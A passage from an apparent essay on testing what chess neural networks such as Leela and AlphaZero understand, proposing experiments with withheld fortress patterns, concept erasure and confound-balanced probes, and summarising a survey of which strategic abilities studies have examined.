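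If this test misleads, the most likely reason is the network's knowledge of mating patterns. It could recognise a promising final arrangement and choose a move that brings a piece closer to it, without working out the moves in between. Failure would also be ambiguous, because Leela's look-ahead may be specialised for opponents who resist and so follow the wrong replies.

### Withholding a pattern from training

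p.b.'s thought experiment about an unseen mate can be adapted to positional concepts. Researchers would choose a pattern that a program can recognise, such as one family of fortresses, and train three networks from the same stored games. One would learn from all the games and another from the games without the pattern. The last would learn from a set with an equal number of random games removed, to show the effect of having less data. They would then compare the networks' value outputs on matched pairs that contain the pattern.

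If the network trained without the pattern judged these pairs about as well as the others did, it must have applied something broader that it learned elsewhere. If it judged them much worse but still judged other fortresses well, it would seem to need examples of each kind of fortress. The test is practical for small networks, since Monroe and Chalmers trained one with six million parameters on 53 million stored games using a single processor. However, a larger network might generalise better.

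Zahavy and colleagues have already done something similar. During AlphaZero's short training, they started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. After training on 36 randomly chosen positions from the Penrose set, it evaluated 88 per cent of the other 17 correctly. They then withheld Penrose's original position and all its variants, also 17 in total, and trained it on the rest. It evaluated two of the 17 withheld positions correctly, or 12 per cent.

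Answering "draw" every time would have scored 15 out of 17 on the withheld family, so the network either had not learned even a crude rule that blocked positions are drawn or did not apply it there. This is consistent with the network having learned a collection of patterns rather than a general concept. But the network was weak, and 36 positions may be too few to learn a general concept from. The result on random positions is less impressive than it looks, because most of them were closely related to training positions and nearly all were draws.

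The main risk in a full experiment is that the training targets still contain information about the withheld fortress. The target move probabilities come from a tree search, which may have reached the fortress from a position several moves earlier and favoured moves that avoid it. Deleting every position that contains the fortress would not remove this information. Researchers would also have to discard positions whose searches reached the fortress, or repeat self-play from the beginning with the fortress excluded.

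Fortresses account for many of the games in which a side with a large material lead fails to win, so a network trained without them would also learn the false rule that such a lead almost always wins. That rule could explain its failure on fortresses. Removing some ordinary wins with the same material would reduce the problem.

### Erasing a concept in quiet positions

Concept erasure removes the information along a direction in the activations. If p is a probe's list of weights for king safety, h the activations and h̄ their average over many positions, then

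h′ = h − p · (p · (h − h̄)) / |p|²

gives every position the same average reading for king safety and leaves the activations at right angles to p unchanged. The network then finishes its forward pass from h′.

The researchers would measure how much the errors of both outputs grow in quiet positions, which have no captures, checks or immediate threats. They would avoid sharp positions because an exposed king there usually comes with a threat, so the errors could grow because the erasure removed information about the threat. They would divide the quiet positions into those where one king lacks shelter and those where both kings are safe, with material matched between the groups. They would also erase random directions that vary as much across positions as the original one.

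Suppose, with invented numbers, that erasing king safety raises the value head's error by 0.10 where a king lacks shelter and by 0.02 where both kings are safe, while erasing random directions raises it by 0.02 in both groups. The selective loss is 0.08, as expected if the network uses the concept. The loss would suggest a general concept if it appeared across many kinds of exposed king, and a pattern if it appeared in only one castled formation. Repeating the test with search would show whether the whole system depends on the concept. In the forgotten puzzles, a search of 800 positions corrected nearly all of the final layer's mistakes. If the same happened here, the concept would matter less to the whole system than to the network alone.

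Erasure would most likely mislead by removing too much. The king-safety direction may also carry information about whether the queens are on the board, how many pieces are nearby or who is winning. The researchers should erase the directions for those features separately and check that each erasure causes a different pattern of losses. Erasure could also remove too little, because several layers can carry the same information. To check for this, they could train a new probe on the altered activations. If it still detected king safety, a small loss would not show that the system doesn't use king safety.

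### Probes that allow for confounds

Researchers can check whether a probe for king safety is merely detecting queens by training it on ordinary positions and testing it on a set in which king safety is uncorrelated with the presence of queens. The test set would contain equal numbers of positions with an exposed king and queens, an exposed king without queens, a safe king with queens, and a safe king without queens.

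Suppose half of the ordinary positions have queens, and a king is exposed in 80 per cent of those and in 20 per cent of the others. A probe that detected only queens would be right 80 per cent of the time on ordinary positions and 50 per cent on the balanced set. If the probe stayed near 80 per cent on the balanced set, it would have to be using something other than queens. The same design can balance material and the number of attackers, but each added feature doubles the number of groups. The test would still need the usual comparison with the raw board.

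Pálsson and Björnsson also compared several types of probe and ways of interpreting their results in a separate study of a leading chess engine. Even a well-controlled probe can't show that a network uses a concept, so probing is best combined with erasure.

The balanced set can be misleading, because its rarer groups may be unusual in other ways. Kings in serious danger without queens on the board tend to appear in unusual endgames. A drop in accuracy there might mean that the probe had relied on queens, or that the network represents unusual endgames poorly. Training a second probe on part of the balanced set would help distinguish these explanations. If it did well on the rest, the network contained the information and the original probe had picked up the wrong signal.

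### Abilities that few studies have tested

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified recent chess research on people, engines and language models. They found 84 groups of publications from 2023 to 2026 that studied some part of strategic reasoning, and recorded which parts each one had directly examined. Choosing a move appears in 63 of them and longer-term planning in only 17. Twenty-four deal with neural or self-trained systems:

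| Ability | Studies of neural systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Choosing a move | 18 |
| Comparing the value of alternatives | 14 |
| Assessing the position | 12 |
| Calculating ahead | 8 |
| Longer-term planning | 6 |
| Generating candidate moves | 5 |
| Explaining a choice | 2 |
| Judging its own reliability | 0 |

Of the 24 studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi classify, twelve measure playing strength, seven measure generalisation or robustness, and only five measure strategic understanding. They warn that a good move is not evidence of a plan. Their classification does not separate positional from tactical assessment. It also does not separate studies that inspect a network's computation from those that observe only its play, so even the six studies on planning may include few that test whether a network represents a plan.

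The counts are approximate because no second person independently coded the whole set. The database searches concentrated on language models, explanation, robustness and human thinking, so they may have missed studies of what self-trained networks represent. The map also leaves out the work on Sokoban, Hex and Go. Even so, it includes 18 studies of move choice and none of self-assessment, and a few missed papers would not make up that difference.

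Self-assessment would be fairly easy to test, because Monroe and Chalmers already train their networks to predict the error in their own evaluations. This extra output speeds up learning. Researchers could record it on the fortress pairs and check whether the predicted error is higher in positions the network evaluates wrongly than in those it evaluates correctly. If so, the network would have some signal that its evaluation was unreliable there, even without a concept of a fortress.
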